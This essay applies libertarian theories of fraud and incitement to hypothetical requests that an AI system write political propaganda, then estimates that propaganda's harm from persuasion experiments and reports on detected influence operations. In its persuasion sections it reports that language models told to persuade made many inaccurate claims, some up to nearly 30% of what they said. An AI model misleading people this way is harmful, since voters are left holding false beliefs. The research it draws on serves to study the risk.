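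Ferguson agrees with Child that libertarian rights don't forbid deceit, because whether an act violates someone's rights depends on what it does to her person or property, not on the intent that makes a false statement a lie. He also doesn't think buyers can solve the problem by contracting for true information, because the seller could lie about that contract and any further contract meant to guarantee it.

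This regress is a problem for anyone who tries to buy a right to the truth, but less of one for Kinsella, because a seller who lies about meeting a condition still hasn't met it. In Ferguson's example, the buyer agrees to take the car "on the condition that it is in good working order", so Kinsella could say the $1,000 never became the seller's.

Ferguson also asks why deceit should invalidate consent when having no good alternatives does not. Both affect what people agree to, and libertarians usually hold a desperate buyer to her bargain. Kinsella could reply that the car buyer made payment conditional on the car working, while the desperate buyer did not make hers conditional on having other options.

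Ferguson's solution is to treat consent as invalid when someone obtains it through an act that a complete theory of morality forbids. Any plausible theory generally forbids lying, so the seller holds the $1,000 unjustly even though his lie violated no libertarian right. The campaign would likewise hold unjustly any donation from either letter if the donor's consent depended on the lie. Ferguson leaves open whether the state should make the campaign pay the money back.

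A libertarian who accepts this solution must give up the common claim that an exchange is just whenever it respects everyone's rights. Bargains with desperate people might also become invalid, if morality requires others to help them. The solution even applies when a man invites a friend who hates surprises to a "quiet dinner" that is really a surprise birthday party. Ferguson accepts that the friend has a moral complaint.

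But Ferguson's solution probably wouldn't cover the polling-date messages. It works by invalidating consent, and a voter who stays home because of a false date hasn't consented to anything the sender proposed. Still, a developer who relied on the wrongness of lying to protect donors would need a reason to ignore that wrongness when a user asked for those messages.

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner, in *Asymmetric information, libertarianism, and fraud* (2019), agrees that a legal ban on fraud does not follow from libertarian first principles. But he argues that those principles permit a ban and under certain conditions require one, and that a libertarian can call some fraudulent exchanges morally invalid without an external theory. A libertarian legal system could therefore ban the donation letter, and would have to if Steiner's conditions were met. An AI developer who followed him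 would need to check whether they were met, because the non-aggression principle alone would not settle the request.

The blog Natural Rights Libertarian likewise finds that neither self-ownership nor Rand's ethics provides a clear basis for banning fraud. It instead bases the ban on "respect for persons", an idea taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick. That principle would easily cover the donation letter, and it might also cover the wrong polling date, because the sender manipulates voters to keep them from acting on their own choices. But it would be hard to limit the principle to those two cases, since a campaign that invents the hospital claim also manipulates the people who believe it.

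## Checking whether the words make others' violence the speaker's own

Posts that urge a crowd to attack election workers take no property from their readers, so they are not fraud under Kinsella's theory. If they violate the non-aggression principle, it is because of what the crowd does after reading them. Libertarians disagree about when a speaker is responsible for a crowd's actions.

### Rothbard's rule and its exceptions

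Rothbard thought that merely urging a riot may be immoral but is not a crime, and that the law should punish only the rioters. His example in *The Ethics of Liberty* is a man called Green, who shouts "Go! Burn! Loot! Kill!" at a crowd and takes no further part in the crimes that follow. In *For a New Liberty*, he argued that punishing the speaker makes sense only if we deny that his listeners have free will and assume that his words leave them no choice but to riot.

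Rothbard qualified this in two ways. He counted a threat as aggression if it was palpable, immediate and direct. He also thought Green would be at least as guilty as the others if he had joined a plan to commit the crimes and then told them to go ahead.

In *Reply to Matt Mortellaro on “Block’s Paradox”*, Walter Block (2009) adds that someone who pays for a murder, or forces another person to commit one, is guilty of it because of their relationship with the killer. Green deals with the rioters at arm's length, but a client who pays a hit man helps him, since the killer can spend the fee on a getaway car or a hiding place. Block also considers Hitler and Stalin mass murderers, even if they never killed anyone themselves, because their orders carried an implied threat.

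Kinsella calls these exceptions ad hoc in a 2023 chapter on causation. A hit man can turn down the job, and a soldier under threat still makes a choice. If the rioters' free will means Green isn't responsible, the hit man's free will should mean the client isn't either. Kinsella also doesn't see why money should be special. A woman who persuades her lover to kill her husband gets the same result whether she offers cash or sex. As for implied threats, he doubts that President Truman threatened the airmen who dropped the atomic bombs on Japan.

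Block (2011) replies in *Rejoinder to Kinsella and Tinsley on Incitement, Causation, Aggression and Praxeology* that his arm's-length rule has no exceptions, though he grants that it can be hard to say how closely two people are connected. Kinsella objects that this merely restates the rule without explaining why a speaker who whips up a lynch mob isn't cooperating with the mob.

In *Causation and Responsibility*, Mortellaro (2009) agrees with Kinsella that the exceptions are arbitrary, but he would drop them and keep the rule. He asks whether the people who carried out the violence knew what they were doing, and whether the person behind them was necessary to the crime. He holds a getaway driver responsible because the driver plays a necessary part in the robbery, but not a client who only pays a hit man, because the killer could have committed the murder without him.

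Mortellaro extends this to threats. Suppose Al threatens to shoot Ben unless Ben kills Carl, and Ben obeys. Carl's family then has a claim against Ben, and Ben has a claim against Al, but the family has none against Al. The position is consistent, but Block points out that the victims of Nazism and Communism could then seek redress only from guards and soldiers, not from Hitler or Stalin. Most people would probably take that as a reason to reject the theory.

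### Using people as means

Kinsella and Tinsley (2004), in *Causation and Aggression*, start from the idea that an action is the intentional use of means to reach an end. A murderer uses a gun to kill, so we blame him and not the bullet. They argue that he can also use other people as his means. On their account, a speaker is an aggressor if he intentionally uses others to invade someone's body or property.

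Kinsella and Tinsley's first example is a terrorist who sends a letter bomb by courier. The courier doesn't know what he is carrying, and the bomb goes off only when the victim opens the package. If every free choice broke the chain of causes, the courier's delivery would clear the terrorist, and the victim's decision to open the package would make his death a suicide. They consider this absurd and borrow a rule from ordinary law that a later event breaks the chain only if nobody could have foreseen it. A terrorist certainly expects someone to open the package.

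Mortellaro points out that the courier in the letter bomb example doesn't know what he is doing, while rioters do, so the example doesn't settle the argument about riots. The firing squad is a closer comparison because the riflemen know exactly what they are doing. Kinsella and Tinsley still hold the commander who shouts "Fire!" as responsible as the riflemen. In that setting, he uses the word to get the prisoner killed. Kinsella and Tinsley quote the legal philosopher Frank van Dun, who wrote that Hitler, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin were not "innocent practitioners of free speech" while their compatriots blew up towns and villages.

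Rothbard could reach the same verdict about the commander, who is plainly part of a plan. He disagrees with Kinsella and Tinsley about a speaker who has no rank, pays nobody and has made no plan with the crowd. They think this speaker's guilt depends on whether he intended the violence and chose means that brought it about, and they leave that to a judge or jury who know the circumstances.

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe takes a position between these. In a passage Mortellaro quotes, Hoppe says that a man who merely tells another he wishes a third person were dead is not liable if the listener kills that person. He suggests the answer might change if the speaker paid the killer or led a gang the killer belonged to. Mortellaro notes that this may not differ much from Block's view, because Hoppe never says what else would count as incitement.

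Mortellaro also argues that making incitement a crime fits badly with Kinsella's theory of punishment, which lets victims do to an aggressor roughly what he did to them. On that theory, if Green only spoke, his victims could at most incite others against him. The objection works only if Green did nothing more than speak, which Kinsella denies. Kinsella also holds that two criminals can each be fully responsible for the same harm, so punishing Green need not let the rioters off. For example, if two men steal $10,000 and one is penniless, the other owes the victim the whole sum.

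Kinsella also argues from self-defence. He imagines a Jewish woman whom the Nazis have forced to clean Hitler's office while they hold her family in a concentration camp. If giving orders isn't aggression, it would be murder for her to kill Hitler. This is a strong objection to Mortellaro's version, though Block can answer it by calling Hitler's orders threats.

### The posts against election workers

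Suppose a user posts messages urging a crowd of 500 people outside a counting centre to attack the election workers, and 20 people from the crowd break in and beat them. Under Rothbard's rule, the 20 attackers are criminals, but the user is not unless he took part in planning the attack. The workers may defend themselves, but nobody may use force to make him stop posting. An AI system that refused requests only when they involved aggression under this rule would write the posts for him.

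The answer changes if the user is working with the attackers. If he had arranged the break-in with them that morning, Rothbard's conspiracy exception would apply. If he had posted "we are coming in at six" to the staff, that could also count as a threat. A message urging the crowd to attack is harder to treat as a threat, because the speaker is telling others to use force without saying that he will.

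On Kinsella and Tinsley's account, the user is an aggressor if he wanted the attack and used the posts to bring it about. The attackers' freedom to choose otherwise does not excuse him. A radical libertarian might reply that election workers serve the state and are fair targets, but he would have to show that counting votes invades someone's person or property.

The theories also differ when nobody attacks. Kinsella says that a man who tries and fails to start a lynching might be guilty of attempted aggression. Hoppe thinks a husband who puts what he believes is poison in his wife's tea is liable even if the pharmacist sold him something harmless. Mortellaro and Block disagree, arguing that the husband has done no harm to compensate. Attempts matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to refuse a request, because nobody knows yet whether an attack will follow.

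Unlike the innocent courier, who can't see inside the package, an AI system can process the text of a request. Kinsella offers a better comparison when he says it would make no difference if the terrorist sent the bomb by robot or drone. If an AI system is a tool, it doesn't aggress, but the person using it might. A refusal rule based on his theory would therefore have to depend on what the user is trying to do.

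### Speaking for taxes

Kinsella and Tinsley ask whether someone who votes or speaks for socialism is a cause of the aggression that state agents later commit. They list this as a hard case, alongside a general whose troops kill people and a witness whose lies send an innocent man to prison, and say only that the answer depends on context.

The question is awkward for anyone who shares Rothbard's view that taxation is robbery. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet supporting a school levy of $300 a year on each of 20,000 households. She wants voters, councillors and tax collectors to raise $6 million a year, partly from people who don't consent. If taxation is aggression, she seems to be using other people to invade property.

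An AI system that followed this reasoning would refuse to write the leaflet but could write one against the levy, since opposing a tax invades nobody's property. It would be just as one-sided on most of ordinary politics, refusing to write speeches in favour of public hospitals, state pensions or a larger army. A libertarian might accept this in theory, but few other people would trust such a system with political questions.

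The consequences are even stranger outside AI. The principle allows force against aggressors, so the woman who wrote the leaflet might be liable to punishment. Mortellaro argues that Kinsella and Tinsley's reasoning would make aggressors of "the vast majority of the world's population", because nearly everyone supports some kind of state. Even a libertarian who wanted taxes to pay only for police and courts would be an aggressor.

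Rothbard's rule avoids this by protecting the leaflet, but it also protects the call to attack election workers. It would even protect a broadcaster who told his listeners to massacre their neighbours, as long as he had no further connection with the killers. A developer who relied on the rule would therefore permit such incitement, while one who combined the wider account with the view that taxation is aggression would risk refusing tax leaflets.

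The developer could avoid the problem with taxes by denying that taxation is aggression. The wider account would then condemn the calls for violence but not the school levy. However, the claim that taxation is aggression is central to Rothbard's politics, so denying it gives up much of what many libertarians use the non-aggression principle to show.

### Intent, foreseeability and distance

A libertarian who wants to keep that claim could look for a narrower test of responsibility. Kinsella and Tinsley rely mainly on intent, which they explain with two cases from the German legal philosopher Adolf Reinach. In the first, a man sends someone into a forest, hoping that lightning will strike him, and it does. Reinach thought the man caused the death but should go unpunished, because he only hoped for it. In the second, the man can calculate exactly when and where lightning will strike, sends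 his victim there, and is guilty of the killing.

Kinsella and Tinsley use these cases to argue that people who merely approve of violence are not responsible for it. When Israel assassinated the Hamas founder Ahmed Yassin in 2004, many people were pleased, but they had done nothing to bring it about. By similar reasoning, one voter among 10 million might be more like the man who hopes for lightning than the man who can predict it.

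This helps ordinary voters more than effective campaigners. A campaign manager who reaches every household and expects to win can't say she was only hoping. She also can't say she wanted schools, not taxes, because Reinach held that a person intends the means to his goal as well as the goal. An heir who kills for an inheritance still intends the death. Most incitement falls between Reinach's two cases. For example, a user might think there was a one-in-ten chance that the crowd would attack, which is more than idle hope but far from certainty.

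In *Compossible Rights Must Restrict Speech*, Wong argues against relying on intent at all, though the argument is about moral rights in general. Wong imagines a man who knows that the word "xylophone" will send a friend on a killing spree but says it anyway, only to praise an album. In Wong's view, the man's speech is impermissible although he means no harm, while a lecturer who assigns fascist writings does nothing impermissible even if he secretly hopes they will convert his students. Reinach's cases account for both examples fairly well, since the man knows what his word will cause and the lecturer only hopes for a result.

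Foreseeability works less well on its own. When voters approve a levy, officials will almost certainly collect it. Riots are much less predictable, and Block has pointed out that many speakers try hard to incite one and fail. A foreseeability test could therefore condemn the school leaflet more readily than the call to attack election workers.

Wong instead asks whether the speech was necessary to the violence. If a leader's followers would have had no other reason to attack, his call to attack is impermissible. Mortellaro also asks about necessity but clears the soapbox orator, because he asks whether the rioters *could* have acted without him, whereas Wong asks whether they *would* have. Wong's question fits incitement better, since the purpose of inciting people is to make them do what they otherwise would not. But if two radio stations called for the same massacre and either broadcast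 would have been enough, neither would count as necessary, while a speech that tipped a close vote on the school levy would.

The distance between the words and the force separates the two examples better. The posts are addressed to people who could attack within minutes. The leaflet is addressed to voters, whose decision passes through a council and a tax office before anyone threatens a household that refuses to pay. Under American incitement law, courts also consider, among other things, whether violence is imminent. Distance can't just mean the number of steps, though, because a president may be many steps away from the pilot who drops a bomb. Kinsella would say that the chain of command lets the president use the pilot as his means.

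The most workable middle position combines these tests. A speaker shares responsibility when he urges a particular invasion, addresses people who can carry it out, and has good reason to expect that they will. The posts and the firing-squad commander's order meet all three conditions, but the school leaflet does not. A letter urging a tax inspector to seize a neighbour's car would also meet them, if taxation is robbery. A speaker who spends months calling a minority vermin but leaves someone else to give the order would escape responsibility.

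Kinsella's complaint about Block's exceptions also applies to the combined test. The non-aggression principle doesn't determine how direct a call to violence must be or how likely the violence must be. A developer who adopted the test would do so largely because it gives sensible results.

### How lies can affect responsibility

For Rothbard and for Kinsella and Tinsley, responsibility for violence doesn't depend on whether the speaker's words are true. A command such as "Fire!" can't be false. An accurate post giving an election worker's home address can help a mob as much as an invented story about her. If the user posts it wanting the mob to attack, Kinsella and Tinsley's account could condemn him.

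Lies still matter when they change what the listeners think they are doing. Mortellaro makes an allowance for a hit man fooled into thinking his target is a criminal who deserves to die. Suppose a user invents a story that an election worker murdered a child, and a crowd kills her, believing she deserves it. The crowd is a little like the courier, because it doesn't realise it is violating her rights. On Mortellaro's test, the liar might be responsible for the killing, while someone who openly said "she is innocent, kill her anyway" would not be.

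Block makes a similar allowance when the lie deceives the victim. He imagines two strangers on unowned land with a hidden trap between them. If one only tells the other to come closer, Block considers him innocent of murder. But if he says he wants to hand over a $100 bill and is too lazy to walk, Block considers that fraud, and he counts fraud that kills an innocent victim as murder. An AI system that followed Block might write "come here" but refuse to write the line about the money. Block's verdict is hard to reconcile with Kinsella's theory of fraud, since the victim hands nothing over.

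The invented bribery story could raise the same issue if the user gives it to the police as sworn evidence and they arrest the candidate. The user would then resemble the lying witness in Kinsella and Tinsley's list. Kinsella quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that when false witnesses leave a judge no way to save an innocent man, the witnesses are the ones who put him to death.

### The ministry's campaign

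The contractor who wants posts from a thousand invented citizens praising a war isn't asking anyone to attack a particular person. The platform may have a complaint about the fake accounts, but that doesn't settle whether the posts make the contractor responsible for the war. If the war is purely defensive, there may be no aggression for him to be responsible for.

Rothbard thought propaganda was essential to the state. In his essay "Anatomy of the State", he argued that a government can't rule for long by force alone, because it needs most people at least to put up with it. Intellectuals persuade them to do so, and the state gives the intellectuals income and status in return. He also said that most people adopt ideas passively from intellectuals. This is in tension with his claim that a crowd freely decides whether to follow Green. If people are so easily led, it is less clear why their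 free will should absolve the person who leads them.

Mortellaro denies that the state needs supporters. He points out that private criminal gangs operate even when the community opposes them. On his view, the contractor is not responsible for the war, because the ministry could fight it without him. Rothbard's account of the state gives the contractor a larger role, but Rothbard's rule about incitement protects the contractor unless he has joined a plan to commit the crimes.

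The contract with the ministry makes that exception relevant, because the contractor and the ministry are no longer independent of each other. But the contractor is paid to write, not to kill like Block's hit man. Paying him makes the ministry responsible for his posts, but it doesn't make him responsible for the bombing. To condemn him, Block would have to show that the posts help the war as a getaway car helps a robbery. That would be easier to show if the posts told soldiers to shoot prisoners than if they told civilians to be proud of the army.

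On Kinsella and Tinsley's account, the contractor would be an aggressor if the war were unjust and he used public support to help the ministry fight it. He might plausibly say he only wanted the fee. Reinach's heir only wanted the inheritance, but he needed the death to get it, whereas the contractor gets paid even if the campaign fails. A firm verdict therefore requires more facts, including whether the war is just, which an AI system can rarely determine from a request for posts.

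Some libertarians would object more simply that the ministry is spending tax money. If taxation is robbery, the contractor's fee is stolen money, and taxpayers who oppose the war are paying for posts that praise it. This is a real complaint within Rothbard's theory, but it has nothing to do with the posts' content, since an unpaid volunteer could publish the same words without using anyone's taxes.

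The objection also covers far more than propaganda. A state-school teacher who wants a lesson plan is on the public payroll, and so is a nurse who needs a leaflet about measles. Block discussed guilt for serving the state in a separate paper on working for it and donating to it. He has generally defended libertarians who accept government money, arguing that the state has no just claim to it. He has put more weight on what they do and whether they support the state's aggression. By that standard, the teacher could be innocent and the contractor guilty, even if the same treasury paid both.

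A rule against helping with any tax-funded request would therefore be too broad. A narrower rule would allow the ministry's posts, as far as responsibility for violence is concerned, unless they called for particular acts of aggression or were part of a plan to commit them.

### Streicher, Fritzsche and the Rwandan broadcasters

International courts have decided similar questions about real propagandists. In 1946, the Nuremberg tribunal that tried leading Nazis convicted Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, of crimes against humanity and sentenced him to death. He had called for the extermination of the Jews while he knew that Germany was killing them in the East. The tribunal acquitted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war.

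The Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Hans Fritzsche on every count. Fritzsche was a popular radio commentator who ran the propaganda ministry's radio division. The judges found that he had meant to stir up support for Hitler and the war, not to incite Germans to commit atrocities. He had sometimes broadcast false news, but they did not think the prosecution had proved he knew it was false. The Soviet judge dissented.

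Rothbard's rule would probably clear Streicher as well, unless a prosecutor could show that he had joined a plan to carry out the killings. Even under Kinsella and Tinsley's account, he might not be guilty of murder, because they require that the speaker help cause the violence, and the tribunal did not link any particular killing to a particular article. A libertarian court might have to treat his calls for extermination as attempts, which Block and Mortellaro don't think the law should punish.

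Timing matters more in the Rwandan cases. In 2003, the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura* for their part in the 1994 genocide. In 2007, its appeals judges overturned some of the convictions. They found that RTLM's broadcasts had stirred up ethnic hatred before 6 April 1994, when the president's plane was shot down and the mass killing began, but they did not find that those broadcasts had directly incited genocide. They found direct incitement in some later broadcasts, and upheld the conviction of Ferdinand Nahimana, one of the founders, for failing to prevent or punish them. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime in international law even if nobody acts on it.

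These judgments come close to the middle position. They also show its main weakness, since months of hateful broadcasts may have made listeners more willing to obey the calls to kill that followed. The posts against election workers resemble the later RTLM broadcasts in directness, though not in scale. The ministry's campaign is closer to Fritzsche's work. State funding did not decide the Nuremberg cases. The judges convicted Streicher, who owned his newspaper privately, and acquitted Fritzsche, who had worked for a ministry.

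## Estimating how much harm AI-written propaganda does

Most libertarian readings of the non-aggression principle permit the invented bribery story, the hospital claim and even the messages with the wrong polling date. A critic can object that the principle overlooks a serious harm to the public, but that objection needs evidence of the harm. It is much weaker if AI-written propaganda hardly ever changes what people believe or how they vote.

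The evidence comes from two kinds of research. Experimenters expose recruited participants to persuasion by AI and measure how far their opinions move, and they have found large effects. Investigators look for real campaigns and try to estimate how many people saw them. They have mostly found small audiences.

### Persuasion in experiments

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 adults in the UK to discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions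 would raise this to 15.9 points.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. However, many of the models' claims were wrong. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

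These errors don't show that lying works better than telling the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, false claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A campaign against a new tax probably has plenty of true facts to choose from and may gain little by adding the false claim about hospitals. The user who invents the bribery story has no true facts to use instead, so experiments about policies are little help in predicting how well his lie would work.

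The six requests are for text that people read, not for conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word messages. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results differ on how much conversation adds, but neither suggests that plain text is harmless.

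Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion in a setting closer to real voting in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they had people talk to a model that supported one of the two main candidates. The American sample was roughly 2,300 people, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' preferences by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale.

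Fewer people changed how they said they would vote. After talking to a model that supported Kamala Harris, Americans were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her. The model that supported Donald Trump gained him 1.4 points. The effects were larger in Canada, where Lin and colleagues found a gain of 7.2 points for Pierre Poilievre when the model could use facts and 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them. In Poland, people who talked to a model supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people whose model supported his rival. That comparison combines the effects of two models supporting opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of either one alone.

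The American models also made their own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, but had no significant effect on the other side's supporters. This is slightly reassuring about attempts to talk opponents out of voting. It doesn't help much in estimating the harm from the wrong polling date, since a voter who believes the false date still intends to vote.

More recent experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

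The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

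The same team tested whether AI could raise money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, both compared with a chat about something non-political. A dishonest fundraiser could do a lot of damage with such an AI, but Kinsella's theory already treats her letter about the buses as fraud.

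### How quickly the effects fade

A campaign gains a vote only if the voter is still persuaded on polling day. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a third of the effect in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* lasted for more than a month.

Most of the persuasive effect fades over several months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the people who had debated policies with an AI or a human. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

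A 1.9-point effect most of a year after a single conversation is still surprising, and people might have many such conversations. Fading also matters less if a campaign releases a lie like the bribery story the night before an election, because readers then have to believe it for only a few hours.

### Paying for attention

An experimenter can pay people to discuss a tax for ten minutes, but a campaign has to find people willing to do it without being paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much finding them would cost.

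Chen and colleagues first tested chatbots against videos of human advocates and real campaign adverts, in two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. The AI models that later beat champion debaters were quite different, which may explain their better results. Chen and colleagues' chatbots wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, about as many as the 2026 models wrote in a single reply. Their instructions also emphasised listening and building rapport, which the 2025 British experiments suggest is less effective than giving people information.

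The researchers then bought adverts on Meta that invited people to chat. One advert offered $1 for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video adverts on YouTube.

That comparison is too favourable to chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would remain in real life, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect. They acknowledged both choices. If adverts keep 14% of their effect, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, and chatbots cost roughly seven to ten times as much as adverts.

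"Persuaded voter" is also a generous description, because someone can change her mind about one policy and still vote for the same party. The figures rest on a 5-point rise in support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, measured about five weeks later.

Besides chatting, AI can write adverts very cheaply, but YouTube charges the same to show an advert whoever wrote it. Cheaper writing therefore saves little for campaigns that already spend most of their money on reaching people.

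### Campaigns that investigators have caught

Real influence operations show how hard it is to get an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In one case, a user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

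The account behind the popular post had more than 600,000 followers, while the other had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts. Six posts are a small sample, but the same model wrote them from the same prompt, so the writing is unlikely to explain such a large gap. For the contractor with a thousand invented citizens, writing their posts is therefore easier than getting people to read them, because few people will read praise of the war from accounts that nobody follows.

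Other operations did even worse on social media. A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, produced YouTube videos with single-digit views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv got 108 views. OpenAI's model had refused to help plan that campaign, which apparently went ahead without its help. A network defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina typically got single-digit engagement on its Facebook posts.

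But the Argentine network did get some articles onto regional news sites. Another operation, probably Russian, placed articles on African news sites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found no credible evidence that this supposed scholar exists. On a six-level scale of impact, OpenAI rated both operations slightly above Rybar's because they had reached mainstream news outlets. Propaganda on a news site can reach the site's existing audience and gain some of its credibility, advantages that a new account on X doesn't have.

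OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One group wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs. OpenAI found no evidence that either had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company has an interest in this subject, since it depends on data centres and the second group was probably also attacking OpenAI. But it probably wasn't exaggerating the threat, since it reported that the posts had failed.

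As of early October 2026, nobody can know how AI-written propaganda will affect the results of the US midterm elections in November. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations are already using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters and other members of the public. These conversations resemble the experiments much more than posts on X do, but the fact that campaigns use them doesn't show that they change votes.

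### Why the experiments and the investigations disagree

Differences in attention probably explain most of the disagreement. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid, whereas someone scrolling past a post may not read to the end. Hackenburg and colleagues noted about both their 2025 and 2026 results that long, information-rich conversations persuade people best but may be hard to get outside a paid survey.

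Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Covert operations hide this, which might make them more persuasive. On the other hand, participants in an experiment usually hear one side, while voters in an election hear from both. If the Harris and Trump campaigns each reached the same voters with a chatbot, a gain of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump would leave a net change of only 0.7 points. The effects might not subtract exactly, but rival campaigns would certainly offset some of each other's influence.

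Detected operations are also unrepresentative. OpenAI mainly sees people who use its own models, and the operator behind the campaign against Takaichi described colleagues running Chinese models on their own equipment. Careful propagandists are presumably harder to catch. But a large audience attracts investigators, so the undetected operations aren't necessarily the most successful.

Finally, the investigators measure views, which show that a post appeared on a screen but not whether anyone believed it. An article that 500 local officials read could matter more than an operation with 150,000 views, which might have changed no minds.

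### From ten million voters to changed votes

An estimate has to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a campaign tries to get 10 million voters to talk to a chatbot that supports its candidate. The table follows those voters from the first advert to polling day.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Assumption |
| Reached: the advert appears on their screen | 50%, or 5,000,000 | 90%, or 9,000,000 | Assumption |
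| Attended: they hold a conversation | 0.2%, or 10,000 | 0.9%, or 81,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| Persuaded: they change their stated vote | 1.4%, or 140 | 7.2%, or about 5,800 | Lin and colleagues, for Trump and Poilievre |
| Still persuaded on polling day | 14%, or about 20 | 42%, or about 2,450 | Hackenburg and colleagues for the low case, Hackenburg and colleagues for the high case |

The high figure for attendance comes from the advert that offered $1. An earlier advert without payment produced about a quarter as many conversations per dollar of advertising, which suggests the lower figure of 0.2%. The low case also assumes the conversation takes place five to ten months before the election, rather than one month before as in the high case. Both cases use the rate at which changes in policy opinions fade, because changes in vote choice might fade at a similar rate.

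The campaign therefore changes between 20 and 2,450 votes. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, the 81,000 conversations in the high case would cost about $300,000, or roughly $120 per vote. Holding them the day before the election would raise the total to about 5,800 votes, if no one changed their mind overnight. These numbers are tiny compared with 10 million, but a few hundred votes can decide a close election, as in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

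More than 99% of the voters who see the advert never start a conversation, so better models wouldn't change this result much on their own. Doubling a model's persuasiveness would only double the number of changed votes. But if 10 million people had a conversation of this kind with a chatbot they already use, without needing an advert, the same figures for persuasion and fading would give about 20,000 to 300,000 changed votes. The company that runs a popular chatbot could therefore do much more damage than a customer who asks the chatbot for propaganda.

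Posts could also change more votes than the campaign's chatbot, because nobody has to agree to a conversation. Suppose a post is two-thirds as persuasive as a chat and keeps 14% of its effect in real life, the experts' median figure for adverts. If 9 million voters saw it, it would change about 25,000 votes, using the other high-case figures. But real operations rarely reach that many people. On the same assumptions, Rybar's post with 150,000 views would change about 420 votes, even if every view came from a different voter. That is probably too high, since the experts were estimating the effect of video adverts that viewers can't skip, and people can easily skip a post.

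These totals leave out the effect of an opponent's campaign. They also include votes that human-written adverts would have changed anyway. The harm that AI adds is the total minus those votes.

### False beliefs and lost trust

A changed vote isn't always a harm. The accurate speech against the mayor might change votes too, and few people would object to that. The bribery story seems wrong because it makes people believe something false, and far more people could believe it than change their votes because of it. A loyal supporter of the candidate might believe the story and vote for him anyway.

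We can use the experiments to estimate roughly how many falsehoods people could hear. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, or more than 500,000 across the 81,000 conversations of the high case. Under average conditions, models made about one inaccurate claim per conversation, or roughly 9,000 in the low case, which is still hundreds of times the 20 changed votes.

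These figures count the falsehoods people heard, whether or not they believed them. The experiments mainly measured opinions about policies, preferences between candidates and donations. A person could forget most of the false claims within an hour and still keep the opinion those claims helped to form. She could also repeat one to her friends, whom the figures don't count.

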